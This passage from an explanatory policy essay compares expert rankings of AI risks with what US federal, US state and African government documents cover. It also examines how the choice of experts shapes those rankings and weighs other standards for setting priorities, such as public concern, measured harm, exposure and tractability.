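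Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Both shares are well above the 12.5% expected from random choices, but the experts were far from unanimous. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ranked among the most severe risks but was not among the five chosen most often.

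The experts thought AI users and other affected people, such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But they gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues compare this to flying, where engineers and regulators are supposed to protect passengers from danger. Aviation has binding standards and liability to enforce that duty, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefit with everyone. The people most exposed to AI risks therefore have to persuade others to act, which is difficult if they are seldom invited to hearings.

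### A smaller panel in Europe

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round Delphi study on European AI governance, held in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part. In the first round, 22 of them chose up to three risks to democratic societies from a list of eight. Twelve (55%) chose concentration of power in AI companies, ten (46%) chose disinformation and nine (41%) chose discrimination. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

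If one person had switched from concentration of power to disinformation, the two risks would have tied. The wording also favoured political risks, and the list did not include weapons or cyberattacks. Only two of the 22 people worked in industry, which may have made the panel more worried about AI companies. Still, concentration of power ranked highly in both this study and MIT's, even though the questions were different and so were most of the kinds of people surveyed.

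### What American governments write

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. A language model had already sorted them by the 24 risks that the MIT panel rated, which allows a direct comparison with the panel's ratings.

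| Experts' five most severe risks | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 or 160 (16% or 23%) | 48 or 62 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 25 |

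There are two possible figures for weapons and cyberattacks because Hung and colleagues seem to have swapped that risk's description with the one for fraud. Weak security in AI systems themselves was the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents, but it was outside the experts' top five.

Power centralisation is the clearest mismatch. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents rarely cover such risks because these risks raise questions of values and distribution on which the parties struggle to agree. Bachrach and Baratz would also ask who benefits from leaving them out. But the archive mostly excludes general laws, and the government can use antitrust law against a dominant AI company without passing an AI law.

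The count for competitive dynamics may be too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which sorted the documents, warns that its model sometimes marks a document as covering a risk because it contains language about governance. The model may also have counted support for the United States winning a race as concern about racing. The figures also give a minor bill that never got a vote the same weight as a major executive order, so they show what people in government wrote about more than what they treated as urgent.

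*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research papers on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the papers but none of the reports.

There seems to be no similar count for Britain or the EU. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on catastrophic risks as well as misuse, bias and the resilience of society. But this list doesn't show how much attention each subject gets, and the institute said in 2025 that it would not focus on bias.

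### What African governments write

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from 13 countries. All of the strategies presented AI mainly as a way to develop the economy and improve public services. Iluobe and Selvan rated safety coverage as low in six of them.

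When African governments did discuss risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power or the most advanced AI systems. Morocco was the main exception and stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other country. Kenya's strategy also discussed the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", which are close to concentration of power, so the gap may be narrower than Iluobe and Selvan suggest.

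Speeches and strategies sometimes gave different impressions of the same government. Ethiopia's strategy got a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its speeches got a low one. A researcher who read only the speeches would probably conclude that the government had barely thought about risk, while one who read only the strategy might overestimate how much officials were doing.

Governments short of money for hospitals and electricity may give safety low priority because they put development first. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because AI is already causing harm in Africa. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan also say that large technology companies influence which issues governments take up.

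Kenya's experience also helps to explain why disinformation gets more attention than advanced AI. Politicians can see the effects of disinformation, and some are targets of it. Iluobe and Selvan, who thank people at an effective altruism conference for ideas, say that neither kind of risk matters more, but they treat the lack of attention to longer-term risks as a problem. An African minister could reasonably disagree that it is one.

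### Two complaints of neglect

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe complain that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. In their view, officials focus on bias and deepfakes while companies openly try to build systems more capable than humans. They say most officials have never had a serious conversation about loss of control, rather than having considered and dismissed it. They also blame think tanks that discuss extinction in private but leave it out of what they send to governments. These critics, some of whom are professional advocates, call for more advocacy.

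The federal documents support part of this complaint. Only 38 of the 684 mention AI pursuing its own goals, although the MIT panel gave that risk about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But more of them mention dangerous capabilities (123) than unfair discrimination (87), which doesn't suggest that the federal government was preoccupied with bias. Another 84 mentions concern systems that work worse for some groups, though many of these may come from the same documents. The count also ends before Congress's alarm in September 2026.

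Rights and labour groups complain that governments don't consult the people whom AI affects. The Trades Union Congress and its allies made this complaint about the Bletchley Park summit, and no union or civil-rights group testified at either of the Senate's two best-known sets of hearings on AI. Governments can neglect these groups' concerns as much as they neglect loss of control. Only 36 federal documents mention inequality and declining job quality, and seven cover them in detail.

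Even experts who favour public participation may not put it first. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, 45% of the panel named the lack of ways for citizens to take part as one of the most important gaps in the EU's approach, but the same panel ranked citizen participation last among priorities for governing AI. Several experts warned that participation could become a token gesture if nobody had decided how it would affect policy.

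The two complaints call for different remedies. A ministry could resolve the first by studying loss of control privately with a few specialists. To resolve the second, it would have to let affected people help decide what counts as a problem, even if they chose the same risks as the specialists.

### Who counts as an expert

How experts rank AI risks depends partly on which experts researchers choose to survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security specialists rate weapons 4.0 and discrimination 2.5, while civil-rights specialists rate them 3.0 and 3.8. A panel of 70 security specialists and 30 civil-rights specialists would rank weapons first, by an average of 3.7 to 2.9. With 30 security specialists and 70 civil-rights specialists, discrimination would come first, by 3.4 to 3.3, even though each group's ratings were unchanged.

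Members of the MIT panel needed either three substantial research contributions or two years in a relevant job at an AI laboratory, governance or safety organisation, government AI agency, think tank or university. A union official who had spent ten years negotiating over tracking software might not have qualified. Some experts volunteered, and others were suggested by peers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Because 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, the panel is also a doubtful standard for African governments.

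Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had its own panel of 34 to 163 people. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it may have inflated the ratings, since people often study the risks that worry them. The question about top concerns partly avoids this problem because every expert could choose any risk. Weapons and power centralisation ranked high on both questions, so their position is more trustworthy than that of competitive dynamics.

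The panel also partly overlapped with the governments it might be used to judge. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists national policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the experts. If a government's agenda matched the panel's ranking, this could be partly because some of the same people influenced both. Readers of the International AI Safety Report also rely on someone else's choice of experts.

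### Other standards

Public priorities are a natural standard for a democracy. Governments that followed them would probably spend less time on AI, since American voters still ranked it well below their main concerns after the alarm of September 2026. Among AI risks, those to jobs and children would probably come first, judging by the messages that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. But people learn about most AI risks from the news, and coverage differs from country to country, so a government that followed public concern could end up following editors' choices about what to cover.

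Ranking risks by measured harm would favour those that already have victims, such as fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy. People can check measured harm, but it gives no weight to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one risk kills 1,000 people every year, while another has a 0.1% chance each year of killing ten million. The second would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, ten times as many as the first, yet there is a 99% chance that it would kill nobody in the next decade. If its true probability were a hundred times lower, it would kill an average of only 100 people a year, fewer than the first. Past harm doesn't show which probability is right, so governments still need somebody's judgement.

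Hung and colleagues try a standard based on exposure. They put the MIT panel's ratings of how vulnerable each industry is on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on a risk that mention that industry:

gap = vulnerability of the industry − share of documents that mention it

For example, the experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention finance. If every expert had given finance the top vulnerability rating, the gap would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest overall gap of any industry, and healthcare also scored poorly once Hung and colleagues accounted for how detailed the documents were. They use the figures only to rank industries, because a gap of zero would require every document on fraud to mention finance, which would be pointless. The archive also leaves out many general rules that banks and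 hospitals have to obey.

This standard still relies on the MIT panel's opinions, and it is better at showing which industries to look at than which risks to put first. It would hardly rank the risks at all if governments applied it to people instead of industries, because the experts thought users and the public were very vulnerable to almost every risk. That vulnerability would, however, be a good reason for governments to consult both groups.

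A government should also consider how much it could reduce each risk. The MIT panel estimated the risks again, assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%, while the chance from power centralisation fell by about seven, to 11%. This might justify working on competitive dynamics first, even though the experts rated the two risks almost equally severe. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

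Governments also differ in which AI risks they can reduce. Zambia's government has little influence over how an American company trains its next model, but it can prepare for deepfakes in a Zambian election. It may therefore be sensible for Zambia to give most of its attention to disinformation, even if it would be a mistake for the United States to do so.
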